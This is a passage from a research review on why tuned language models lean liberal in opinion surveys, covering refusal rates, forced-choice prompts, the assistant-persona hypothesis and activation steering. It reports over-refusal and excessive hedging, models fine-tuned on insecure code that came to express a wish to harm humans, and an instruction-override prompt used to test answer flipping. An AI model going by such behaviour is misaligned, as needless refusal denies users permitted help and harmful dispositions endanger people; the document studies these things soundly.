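However, approving of a response is different from choosing it over another, and balanced answers may also be longer or better written. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would have reward models score a one-sided answer, a balanced answer and a refusal to the same political question, matched for length and tone.

### Refusals in OpenAI's older models

In the original survey, post-trained models refused less often than base models. The rate was already low in text-davinci-001 (1.8%) and text-davinci-002 (3.8%), neither of which was trained with PPO. AI21's rate also fell, from 21.2% in j1-grande to 13.1% in its tuned version. Even if the base models' near-even answers inflated their rates, a general reward for refusing should have made OpenAI's larger tuned models refuse more often than they did.

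How often a model answers opinion questions can change within months. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave OpinionQA's questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with an instruction to pick the best single option. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. When asked about the future importance of the United States in the world, the March version predicted a decline, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions.

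GPT-3.5's response rate rose by 2% over the same period, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Opinions can therefore change considerably while the response rate stays stable.

A small difference in reward could have produced the large fall in GPT-4's response rate. The odds of not answering rose by a factor of about 143, from 2.4/97.6 to 77.9/22.1. By the formula for the optimum with β at 0.1, this would take a reward about 0.5 higher for declining than for answering. Annotators with that preference would choose the declining reply in only 62% of comparisons.

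This doesn't show that a reward caused the fall, because OpenAI did not publish its changes to the model. A stricter rule on neutrality or SFT data full of neutral replies could have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following simple formatting instructions, so it may have partly ignored the request to pick an option.

Whatever the cause, the low response rate makes GPT-4's lean hard to measure. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are liberal. If it answered 97.6% of the questions, answering the rest would leave the liberal share between 59% and 61%. If it answered only 22.1%, the share could end up anywhere from 13% to 91%.

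### Forced and free answers

Researchers can get around refusals by telling the model that it must choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies with the Political Compass Test had used such prompts. The test offers four responses to each of its 62 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

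The researchers gave ten tuned models the statements and options without requiring a choice. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most, with valid answers to 75.8% of the statements.

In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, but 63 went on to argue for both sides and only 6 refused to answer. Another 22 argued for just one side. A test that treats every invalid reply as neutral would miss any lean in those 22.

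Instructions to choose an answer had almost no effect on GPT-4, but with them GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied when the prompt asked only for a label, but not when it added that the user would otherwise lose their job. A comparison of forced answers can therefore leave out the models that most resist taking sides.

Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model takes only under pressure is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed format as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier work that found similar leanings across different questionnaires. Forced answers can help show which side a model would favour if it took one, but neither they nor OpinionQA can show how often it would take a side in ordinary use.

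Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write longer texts, such as blog posts, about each statement. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes were to the right.

The one-way pattern suggests that the models tended to agree with statements in the multiple-choice format, which could explain the changes without any difference in political views. The writing prompts still required a "clear stance", so the models could answer in free text but were not free to stay neutral.

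### What models do in 2026

Recent assistants more often add opposing views than refuse. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how often models declined political requests and how often they added caveats or counterarguments when a user had asked for only one side:

| Model | Refused | Added opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% |
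| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% |

Models refuse more often when a user asks directly for an opinion. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of such conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7.9%. When the user argued for a position instead, no model refused more than 1% of the time.

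Writing tasks also produce few refusals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had models write about issues in the 2026 Swedish election and found refusals in only 0.9% of 146,350 texts. *Think Again!* (2025) reports that most models also refused fewer opinion questions when prompted to reason than when they answered directly.

A survey question resembles a direct request for an opinion, so models may refuse more often in surveys than in other conversations. Models also often present opposing arguments, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models still leaned liberal.

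### When refusals could create a political lean

Rewarding a model for hedging and refusing can explain why it gives fewer answers, or answers closer to the middle. It can explain a liberal lean only if the model hedges or refuses more often where it would otherwise give a conservative answer. This could happen because the model treats the two sides of an issue differently, or because it stays neutral on some topics and not on others.

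Models sometimes refuse to argue one side more often than the other. In a fact-checking experiment, *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) asked a model to write documents for and against various claims. The model refused 5.3% of the time when asked to support a claim, but only about 0.1% of the time when asked to argue against one. This is a difference between support and criticism, but it would produce a liberal lean if the claims the model refused to support came mostly from the right.

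*Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models paired prompts about international conflicts to see whether they treated the countries alike. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B refused at almost the same rate, in 21.1% and 22.2% of their responses. But GPT-OSS-120B refused one prompt in a pair and answered the other in only 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen3.5-122B. So a model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to whether it refuses evenly.

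Refusals can also depend on the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how strongly a model's stance followed the user's apparent views. For Google's Gemma on climate change, the slope of that relationship was 0.20 with refusals left out and 0.69 with each refusal scored as 5, the midpoint of the scale. Gemma refused mainly with sceptics, so the midpoint scores made it seem to move towards their views. OpinionQA's main test avoids this problem because its prompts don't describe a user.

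*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused at different rates across groups, and argues that evaluations can't detect this kind of bias if they filter out refusals before scoring. Its evidence comes from a single model, and some of the differences between nationalities may have arisen because prompts about North Korea triggered refusals related to sanctions.

So the premise is plausible, but these studies show unevenness between countries, users and kinds of request, not between liberal and conservative answers. Researchers could test it by forcing a model to answer the questions it refuses, recording which side it picks, and comparing the refusal rates for the two sides. This would work only for models that answer when forced, which GPT-4 did not.

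Even if the premise were confirmed, it would explain little of the original liberal shift, because OpenAI's larger tuned models rarely refused and no question dropped out of the score. Uneven use of middle options could have had a larger effect, but it would bring a model closer to liberals only if the model picked those options mainly in place of conservative answers. Santurkar and colleagues' published scores don't show how often models made that substitution.

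## The helpful-assistant persona

According to the persona hypothesis, a tuned model's opinions come with the character of a polite, careful AI assistant. The refusal "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also fits this character. A base model can continue text as many kinds of writer, from a preacher to an angry forum poster. Post-training makes the assistant the default, and the tuned model then answers a survey as similar writers would in the training text. Its answer on gun laws could therefore change even if no annotator or rule dealt with guns.

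The fullest statement of the general idea comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, which treats the assistant as something like a character in a story that the language model writes. Applying it to opinion surveys takes three premises:

1. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters.
2. Post-training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it.
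3. Writers who resemble this character express more liberal opinions in the training text than other writers do.

Researchers have a good deal of evidence for the first two premises. The third contains all the politics, and it has the least support.

### How a character could bring opinions with it

Marks and colleagues suggest asking of any training example, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training then makes the assistant more like that sort of character. A strict version of this idea treats post-training as Bayesian updating, with c for a character and D for the training examples:

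P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × P(D | c)

The probability of answer a to survey question q is then an average over the characters:

P(a | q, D) = Σ P(c | D) × P(a | q, c)

Suppose a base model answers a survey question as a patient professional 10% of the time and as a forum commenter 90% of the time. Professionals choose the liberal answer 65% of the time and commenters 48%, so the model chooses it about 50% of the time. Suppose further training then uses ten polite replies about recipes, each twice as likely to come from a professional as from a commenter. The odds that the model answers as a professional rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, or about 99%, and the probability of the liberal answer rises to about 65%, even though none of the replies mentioned politics.

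Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, so the example shows only how the mechanism could work. The probability in the example is also well below the 99% that text-davinci-003 typically put on one option. A persona could produce a probability that high if training narrowed the range of possible personas to something like one individual, who would give the same answer every time. Otherwise, the sharpening effect of preference optimisation would have to account for the difference.

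The hypothesis makes four predictions that researchers can test:

- A base model with a prompt that casts it as an assistant should show part of the shift.
- The shift should reach topics that the post-training data never mention.
- Giving a tuned model another role should undo much of the shift.
- A measure of the persona inside the model should rise and fall with the opinions.

### Base models with an assistant prompt

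Developers can get a rough assistant from a base model without any post-training. According to Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues (2021) did this by placing fourteen sample conversations, each showing a helpful assistant, before the user's request. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the base model must already be able to express any opinions that appear.

A direct test would give a survey to the base model with and without such a prompt, and to the tuned model. If L is the lean on some scale, the share of the shift that the prompt reproduces is

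share = [L(prompted base) − L(base)] / [L(tuned) − L(base)]

If the tuned version leaned 3 points further left than the base version, and an assistant prompt alone moved the base version 1.5 points left, the prompt would account for half of the difference.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) comes close to this test, but uses free-text answers instead of a survey. The researchers prompted the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to behave like tuned models and asked open-ended questions, including some on which opinions differ. The base models' answers were "strikingly similar" to those of the tuned models, which supports the idea that the assistant's way of answering is available before post-training. The result is weaker evidence about lean. The tuned models' answers were longer and combined many of the views that the base model gave in separate answers, so a base model that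 copies this style may only have become more balanced.

A survey version would need two controls, the first of which is for format. Base models often respond incoherently to political questions, and *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) points out that a lean from pre-training might therefore appear only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. Sample conversations could also reveal such a lean by teaching the model to answer the questions. Researchers could compare the assistant prompt with equally long sample conversations in which a different character, such as a blunt sports commentator, answers. If both prompts produced the same lean, the assistant character would not be the reason.

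The other control is to use an older base model, such as davinci, which OpenAI trained before ChatGPT existed. Recent training text contains many conversations with chatbots and articles about them, and Marks and colleagues note that this material seems to influence the personas of newer assistants. A recent base model that continues a conversation as "an AI assistant" might therefore copy ChatGPT's well-documented left-leaning answers.

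Small changes in a prompt can change a base model's apparent politics. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, the base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when one prompt asked for its opinion, and strongly right when the prompt was "Please respond to the provided statement". The different prompts may have led the model to imitate different kinds of writers, which would fit the hypothesis. But the researchers also report large uncertainty for base models because their answers were poor, so much of the difference could be noise.

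### Opinions that no training example contained

The second prediction has strong support outside politics. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century, although no training example mentioned the number of states. The model seems to have generalised from the bird names to the kind of person who would use them.

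A variation of the insecure-code experiment supports this explanation. Training on the same code no longer made the model broadly harmful when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. An obliging assistant would write insecure code on request, so doing so isn't evidence of a malicious character.

Researchers could run the same experiment on political opinions. They would train one copy of a model to write essays in favour of immigration when a user asks for them, and another copy to give the same essays in answer to a neutral question. Both copies should move left by about the same amount if the model only imitates text, but the second should move further if the model infers the assistant's character from its answers.

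*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides evidence that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about people can transfer the characters' traits to the assistant. When helpful and friendly characters in the stories talked about crows after an unrelated trigger, the assistant could pick up the habit. This makes the third premise more plausible, because helpful people with liberal opinions in the training text could influence the assistant in the same way.

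It also causes a problem for the idea of selection. A tendency to mention crows is unlikely to come from any character in the pre-training data, so the assistant must be able to acquire arbitrary new traits. Liberal opinions could likewise come from the post-training data and have no natural connection to helpfulness.

For political opinions, the closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained models on a group's survey opinions and found that the models also expressed the group's opinions on questions outside the training data. Because that training data already contained opinions, a stricter test would train a model only on polite replies about subjects such as recipes, code and travel, and then give it a political survey. Fulay and colleagues did something similar with reward models, which leaned left after training only on factual statements, but a reward model scores text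 and doesn't speak as a character.

### Assigning the model another role

If a model's opinions belong to the assistant character, they should change when the model plays somebody else. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, had both models take the Political Compass Test 100 times without a role and 100 times in each of four political roles. The test gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). The table shows the averages:

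| Role | GPT-3.5, economic | GPT-3.5, social | GPT-4, economic | GPT-4, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.59 | −6.07 | −5.40 | −4.74 |
| Libertarian left | −6.34 | −6.47 | −6.11 | −5.51 |
| Authoritarian left | −7.10 | −2.95 | −6.37 | 2.21 |
| Libertarian right | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.78 | −3.02 |
| Authoritarian right | 2.80 | 3.84 | 3.06 | 4.86 |

GPT-4's answers fell in the correct quadrant for all four roles. GPT-3.5's answers missed it for two, the authoritarian left and the libertarian right. The paper's text lists the authoritarian right as a third miss, but the published averages for that role are in the correct quadrant. Both models' default answers were close to those they gave when playing a libertarian left-winger.

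These large changes fit the persona hypothesis, but they hardly favour it over the other explanations. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, so a model should be able to answer as a right-winger on request wherever its default opinions came from. Roles with no explicit politics are more informative. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 responses to the same test from six models and found that assigned personas could change the answers substantially, and that a persona's gender, class or political orientation affected them more than some other traits did.

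Santurkar and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They steered their nine models towards 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans, on 500 contentious questions. They named the group in the prompt in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biography or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever version best matched the group's opinions, which makes steering look more effective. Even so, most models improved only modestly, and usually by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched some groups better than others.

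The two findings are compatible because a model can switch sides and still gain little on the representativeness score. Suppose 55% of a group agrees with a statement and 45% disagrees. A model that gives 99% probability to "disagree" scores 0.46 with that group. If the assigned role makes it give 99% to "agree", its score rises only to 0.56. Weber and colleagues measured which side the model took, while the steering test measured how well its probabilities matched a divided group.

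A mild role may also leave the lean in place. Aldahoul and colleagues told their models to pretend to be a US voter, yet every model's answers to the 2022 survey came out on the Democratic side. The researchers then dropped the role and compared the two sets of answers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

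The average κ was about 0.7 across the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every prompt. If chance agreement were 50%, a κ of 0.7 would mean that a model gave the same answer to 85% of the questions with and without the role. Rewording the voter prompt also gave a κ of about 0.7, so removing the role changed the answers no more than replacing "pretend" with "imagine" did. When the prompt asked the models to answer "as an LLM", several refused to take positions, but the others had an average κ above 0.6.

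This result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The average American voter is well to the right of these models, so a model that had dropped the assistant persona to play a typical voter should have moved towards the centre. One possible reply is that the model kept the assistant persona while imitating a voter.

Removing the chat format would be another way to take a model out of character. Marks and colleagues find that without it, tuned models usually continue text much as base models do. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, treated a bare request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file. OpinionQA's prompt has no chat turns either, so it is unclear why a persona would affect its results. This isn't a serious problem for text-davinci-003, because its users gave it plain text anyway.

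An assistant's preferences can also appear outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model assigned 88% probability to "heads", which led to the preferred task, and 1% to "tails". Over many variations of the experiment, the base version typically stayed near 50%. Giving a current assistant the same political survey with and without chat formatting would show whether its opinions also appear outside its own turn.

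### Measuring the persona inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it computes the next token. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* describes patterns in these activations that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, such patterns exist for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, though none of these traits is a political opinion. They also report that both prompts and training can strengthen or weaken these patterns.

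The study most relevant to the assistant's character comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and also as themselves. They averaged the activations for each role and computed

v = average activation as the default assistant − average activation in the other roles

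This direction, v, is the Assistant Axis. In all three models, it closely matches the main way the roles differ. Evaluators and consultants are near the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits are near the other. Researchers can move a model along the axis by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it generates text.

The axis also affects base models, which strongly supports the second premise. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models' completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and far fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The assistant persona therefore seems to come largely from human characters the model learned in pre-training.

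It is less clear whether such characters are liberal. The drop in religious purpose fits the finding that OpenAI's tuned models came closest to people who are often not religious. The evidence from personality traits is mixed. Steering made both base models describe themselves as more agreeable, but it made Llama less open, with fewer mentions of being creative or curious. Weber and colleagues cite human research that links both agreeableness and openness to progressive views, though they report a correlation of only 0.02 for agreeableness in a sample of 12,472 people. On that basis, Llama's assistant should be, if anything, slightly less liberal than its other characters.

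Other traits suggest that the assistant persona has mild opinions. "Moderate" was among the five traits closest to Gemma's assistant, and "zealot" was among the five roles furthest from the assistant in both Gemma and Llama. In one published example, Llama played a violent eco-extremist and suggested vandalism and sabotage. When steered towards the assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. The steered answer was less extreme but still pro-environment.

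Lu and colleagues did not measure survey opinions along the axis, so their results don't test the fourth prediction. To test it, researchers could give OpinionQA to a model at several steering strengths and check whether its answers become more liberal as it is steered towards the assistant end. They would also need to steer the model in random directions for comparison, because strong steering in any direction can degrade its answers.

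The study does support the reply about Aldahoul and colleagues' voters. For roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, models typically took on the job but still described themselves as an AI. They became more likely to adopt the role fully, for example by claiming a human name and birthplace, only when they were steered away from the assistant. A role prompt alone may therefore do little to remove the persona. Combining the voter prompt with steering would show whether the liberal lean disappears when the model no longer answers as an AI.

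### Conservative answers on religion

A single character with settled political views should favour the same side on most topics. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 don't quite fit, because both matched liberals best overall but conservatives best on religion. Santurkar and colleagues measured such exceptions with a consistency score:

consistency = share of topics on which the model's closest group is also its closest group overall

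The consistency score covers 23 topics and is averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. If post-training had selected one coherent character, the score should have risen. It was 0.562 for the base model, davinci, 0.405 for text-davinci-001, 0.502 for text-davinci-002 and 0.575 for text-davinci-003. Therefore, text-davinci-003 was hardly more consistent than the base model, and the other two were less consistent.

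The comparison is biased against the hypothesis. A base model that gives near-even answers will match the most evenly divided groups across topics, so it will look consistent without having any character. The score also counts only the closest group, so a tiny difference between liberals and very liberal people can count as an inconsistency. The tuned models were much more consistent on education, staying close to well-educated people across topics. That would fit a persona that is mainly an educated professional and only incidentally a liberal.

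Newer models have exceptions too. Aldahoul and colleagues compared eight by topic and found that Claude gave the most conservative answers on abortion and Gemini on climate. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. The exceptions should fall on the same topics if every company had selected the same helpful assistant, but the companies may have selected somewhat different characters. Lu and colleagues found that Gemma's assistant was calm and systematic, while Llama's was warmer and more sociable.

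Aldahoul and colleagues also report that tuned models are more ideologically consistent than their base versions, which looks like support for a coherent character. Their measure can't provide it. They code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and take the variance of all the answers. For numbers that are all +1 or −1, the variance depends only on the average, m:

variance = 1 − m²

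The models' average variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 to about 73%. A lower variance therefore shows that a model leans further to one side overall, but not whether the exceptions are random or form a sensible pattern.

Supporters of the hypothesis have two replies to the religion result. One is that a polite professional would avoid disparaging anybody's faith, and respectful answers about religion may resemble those of conservatives. This is possible, but the explanation was proposed after the result was known. Researchers could test it by giving an old base model an assistant prompt and checking whether it also gives liberal answers on most topics and conservative ones on religion.

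The other reply is that the assistant is a mixture of characters rather than a single one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers and that it inherits their values, so it may be a patchwork. Conservative answers on religion would then come from one set of speakers and liberal answers on climate from another. This fits the evidence better, but a patchwork could contain almost any combination of opinions, so the hypothesis would predict very little unless researchers could identify the fragments in advance.

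Researchers can check whether a model stays in its assistant role on questions about religion by measuring its position on the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message strongly predicts where the next reply falls on the axis, and that emotional or philosophical conversations move models away from the assistant's end. If questions about religion also do this, the conservative answers might come from a different character. If the model stays firmly in its assistant role, the assistant itself is inconsistent.

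### Whether the persona is a separate cause

Saying that a model gives liberal answers because it plays a character with liberal opinions explains nothing if the answers are the only evidence for the character. The assistant prompt and the Assistant Axis provide evidence for the character that doesn't depend on its politics. They show that the persona exists and affects how harmful, agreeable or religious a model's text is. But no evidence yet links the persona to survey opinions, so a sceptic could still object that the political part of the hypothesis, unlike the rest, only redescribes the shift.

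A second objection is that annotators and rules produce the persona. Lu and colleagues themselves describe it as the product of curated example conversations, reward models trained on human feedback, and written specifications. Developers can also choose a persona deliberately. *Open Character Training* (2025) used hand-written constitutions to train 11 personas into three open models, with DPO followed by SFT. On this view, the developer's choices are the real cause of the model's opinions, and the persona is an intermediate step.

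That is largely right, but if the opinions come with the persona, those choices need not be political to shift the model's opinions. If annotators passed on their own politics, conservative annotators would have trained a more conservative model, but if the opinions come with the character, conservative annotators who rewarded the same polite and careful replies would have trained a model with much the same liberal lean. A developer who wanted different opinions would then have to change the character or separate the opinions from it, and hiring politically balanced annotators would not be enough.

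## What survey answers can and cannot tell apart

Most of the causes proposed for the liberal shift predict a liberal shift, so finding one in a survey does little to show which of them was at work. Suppose four hypothetical causes are equally likely at the start and exactly one of them is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's starting probability by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one:

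P(cause | shift) = P(cause) × P(shift | cause) / Σ [P(cause) × P(shift | cause)]

| Hypothetical cause | Probability before | Probability it gives to a liberal shift | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The observation raises the probability of the leading cause only from 25% to 28%. Liberal shifts in ten independent models would raise it to 59%, but that figure depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, and nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely. Real models also aren't independent, because developers share datasets and train their models on the outputs of one another's models.

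An observation helps more to tell the causes apart when its probability depends on which cause is at work. Suppose the probability of a larger shift on discrimination than on taxes is 0.9 under W and 0.3 under each of the others. Observing it once then raises the probability of W from 25% to 50%.

### What each cause predicts

Each row of the table shows the predictions for one cause, considered alone and assumed to have acted as its supporters propose. Causes with the same letter in a column have the same prediction there, so that column can't tell them apart.

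| Cause | Lean | Concentration | Refusal | Spread across topics | Effect of prompts | Stage of first appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement and sharpening | Enlarges a faint existing lean | Rises a lot (A) | Falls, if base refusals were noise | Wherever the base model had a faint lean | Changes with option order and format | Mostly preference optimisation (C) |
| SFT data | Liberal (A) | Follows the mixture of opinions (B) | Follows the data | Topics in the data and related ones | Survives rewording (A) | SFT (A) |
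| Annotators' opinions | Liberal (A) | Follows the mixture of opinions (B) | No clear change (A) | Most political topics (B) | Survives rewording (A) | SFT or preference optimisation (B) |
| Developer rules | Liberal (A) | No clear prediction | Rises under neutrality rules (B) | Harm, prejudice and disputed facts | Survives rewording (A) | SFT or preference optimisation (B) |
| Reward-model leanings | Liberal (A) | Rises a lot when β is small (A) | No clear change (A) | Uneven, depending on the reward model | Survives rewording (A) | Preference optimisation (C) |
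| Non-commitment | None, unless it is uneven | Rises on middle options | Rises (B) | Contested topics | Weakens when the prompt forces a choice | SFT or preference optimisation (B) |
| Persona | Liberal (A) | Rises a lot if the persona is narrow (A) | Rises (B) | Most political topics (B) | Weakens under another role | SFT (A), or earlier with an assistant prompt |

The lean column is the least useful for telling the causes apart, because five of the seven share a prediction there. It is also the column that most surveys of chatbots report. The "liberal" predictions in those cells depend on further assumptions, for instance that the annotators were liberal.

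### Differences that a survey can detect

A survey can distinguish sharpening from a change of lean if researchers have the base model and average its answers over every order of the options. Suppose a base model slightly favours the liberal side on 104 of 200 two-sided questions, and the tuned model favours it on 160. Sharpening each answer would have left the count at 104, so the tuned model must have switched to the liberal side on at least 56 questions. A few switches would be weaker evidence of a change of lean, because sharpening whole replies can change which short answer is most likely.

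Refusals are also fairly easy to account for. If the lean remains even when researchers count every missing answer as an answer for the opposite side, selective refusal didn't create it.

To tell a broad shift from a topic-bound one, researchers can calculate the change separately for each topic t:

D_t = L_t(tuned) − L_t(base)

Similar shifts from the base model across topics would suggest that tuning gave the model a general political outlook, while uneven shifts would suggest a narrower cause, such as a rule against prejudice. Measuring the shifts requires knowing the base model's lean on each topic, because a tuned model can be furthest left on a topic where its base model was already far left.

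### Annotators' opinions and their instructions

No survey of a finished model can reliably separate what annotators believed from what the developer told them to reward. In the earlier example, a half-liberal pool with guidelines and a 91% liberal pool without them both picked response A in 69% of comparisons. If two such pools make the same choice in every comparison, their choices train the same model, apart from chance differences between training runs, and a longer survey would only measure the same answers more precisely.

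In practice, preference data shaped by annotators' opinions won't match data shaped by written guidelines on every topic, so how a model's opinions shift across topics gives some evidence of the cause. But annotators who are liberal about discrimination and centrist about taxes can produce the same pattern as a guideline against prejudice. Telling the two causes apart requires information from outside the survey, such as the text of the guidelines or the annotators' own answers to the same questions.

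### What pressure reveals about earlier training

Surveys can recover a little of a model's training history if the prompt pushes the model to change its answers. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had ended training with similar party leanings but had different leanings after the first stage, which was always SFT. In one test, the prompt told the model to disregard earlier instructions and pick the other party's majority answer. In another, it attributed that answer to a source. The outcome was

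flip rate = answers that switch to the other party's / answers that first matched the model's preferred party

The table gives the averages for models with two stages of training:

| Leaning after the first stage | Leaning after the last stage | Flip rate, told to switch | Flip rate, other answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 0.14 | 0.02 |
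| Republican | Democratic | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Neutral | Republican | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Republican | Republican | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Democratic | Republican | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Models that had a clear leaning after SFT changed their answers less easily under pressure, even when later training had reversed that leaning. If an assistant's liberal answers change easily under pressure, it may therefore have been neutral after SFT, which would suggest that the leaning came from the preference comparisons or the reward model.

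However, the flip rate does not reliably identify a model's history. A model that was Democratic throughout had a rate of 0.14, close to the 0.10 of one that went from neutral to Republican, and rates were generally higher for models that ended up Democratic. To interpret a commercial model's flip rate, researchers would need reference models with known histories, preferably from the same family. The figures also come from one Llama model, on questions that its training data covered.

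### What the AI21 exception rules out

AI21's tuned model and the base models were closest in opinion to the same groups, so post-training does not always give a model the profile of OpenAI's assistants. The result rules out little else, because AI21 may have used different annotators, rules, training methods and example replies, and almost any of the candidate causes could have been weaker there.

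The scores that Santurkar and colleagues published do contain some further clues. The table compares the changes from davinci to text-davinci-003 with those from j1-grande to AI21's tuned model:

| Change in score | OpenAI | AI21 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus very conservative | +0.058 | +0.029 |
| Postgraduate minus less than high school | +0.058 | +0.016 |
| Richest minus poorest | +0.040 | +0.008 |
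| Average over five ideological groups | −0.080 | −0.010 |

The ideological shift in AI21's model is half as large as in OpenAI's, but the general fall in scores is only an eighth as large. In AI21's model, the score for very liberal people rose slightly, from 0.780 to 0.782, while the score for very conservative people fell by 0.027. If sharpening were the main reason for the new order of the groups, that order should hardly have changed in a model that was barely sharpened.

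Ideology also moved further than income, relative to OpenAI's model. A single source that was both liberal and well-off, whether a pool of annotators or a professional persona, should have moved the two roughly in proportion. But these are small differences between single models, and AI21's second version may differ from j1-grande in more than its tuning. The differences make it less likely that sharpening is the only cause, but they don't favour any one of the other causes.

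### One developer behind several causes

Comparing more companies wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the causes tend to vary together. The same developer hires the annotators, writes the rules, trains the reward model and shapes the persona. If it wants a chatbot that offends nobody, it will probably write rules against prejudice, choose annotators who apply them well, train the reward model on their choices and use polite example replies.

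For InstructGPT, the researchers who screened the annotators also wrote their instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. After some months, an annotator might not have known which judgements were originally her own and which came from the researchers.

The number of developers is also small. Four yes-or-no features, such as detailed rules or mostly liberal annotators, have 16 possible combinations, so six companies leave at least ten of them empty. If every company with detailed rules also has mostly liberal annotators, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects on the model's opinions.

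### Originating and transmitting causes

The shift may also have no single cause, because some of the candidate causes act in sequence. A cause originates a lean if it determines which side the model comes to favour, and transmits a lean if it passes on or enlarges one that came from elsewhere. Reversing the suspected source while keeping everything else fixed can distinguish the two. If replacing liberal annotators with conservative ones reverses the assistant's lean, the annotators originated it, even though a reward model transmitted it to the assistant.

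InstructGPT's excessive hedging is probably an example of such a chain. OpenAI suspected that it came partly from telling annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The annotators would then have preferred hedged replies, and the reward model would have learned to score those replies higher. If so, the instruction started the hedging, and the annotators and the reward model passed it on. Changing any of the three could have reduced it.

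The same cause can have either role in different cases:

- Annotators transmit the developer's standards when they apply a guideline, and originate a lean when they follow their own politics.
- A reward model transmits a lean that is already in the comparisons. It can also add one from its starting model, as Christian and colleagues found for non-political values, in which case the lean originates in that model's training text.
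- A persona transmits opinions that the developer put into the example replies. If politeness and liberal opinions already go together in the pre-training text, that association is the origin, and the developer's choice of a polite character activates it.

Sharpening mostly amplifies an imbalance that is already there, so it is hard to give each cause a percentage of the shift. In the earlier example, a 70% liberal pool made the liberal response win 59% of the comparisons, and preference optimisation raised this to about 98%. With a balanced pool, the same optimisation would have left the model at 50%. Of the 48-point rise, the imbalance alone accounts for 9 points, the optimisation alone for none, and the remaining 39 appear only when both are present.

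### Experiments that vary more than one factor

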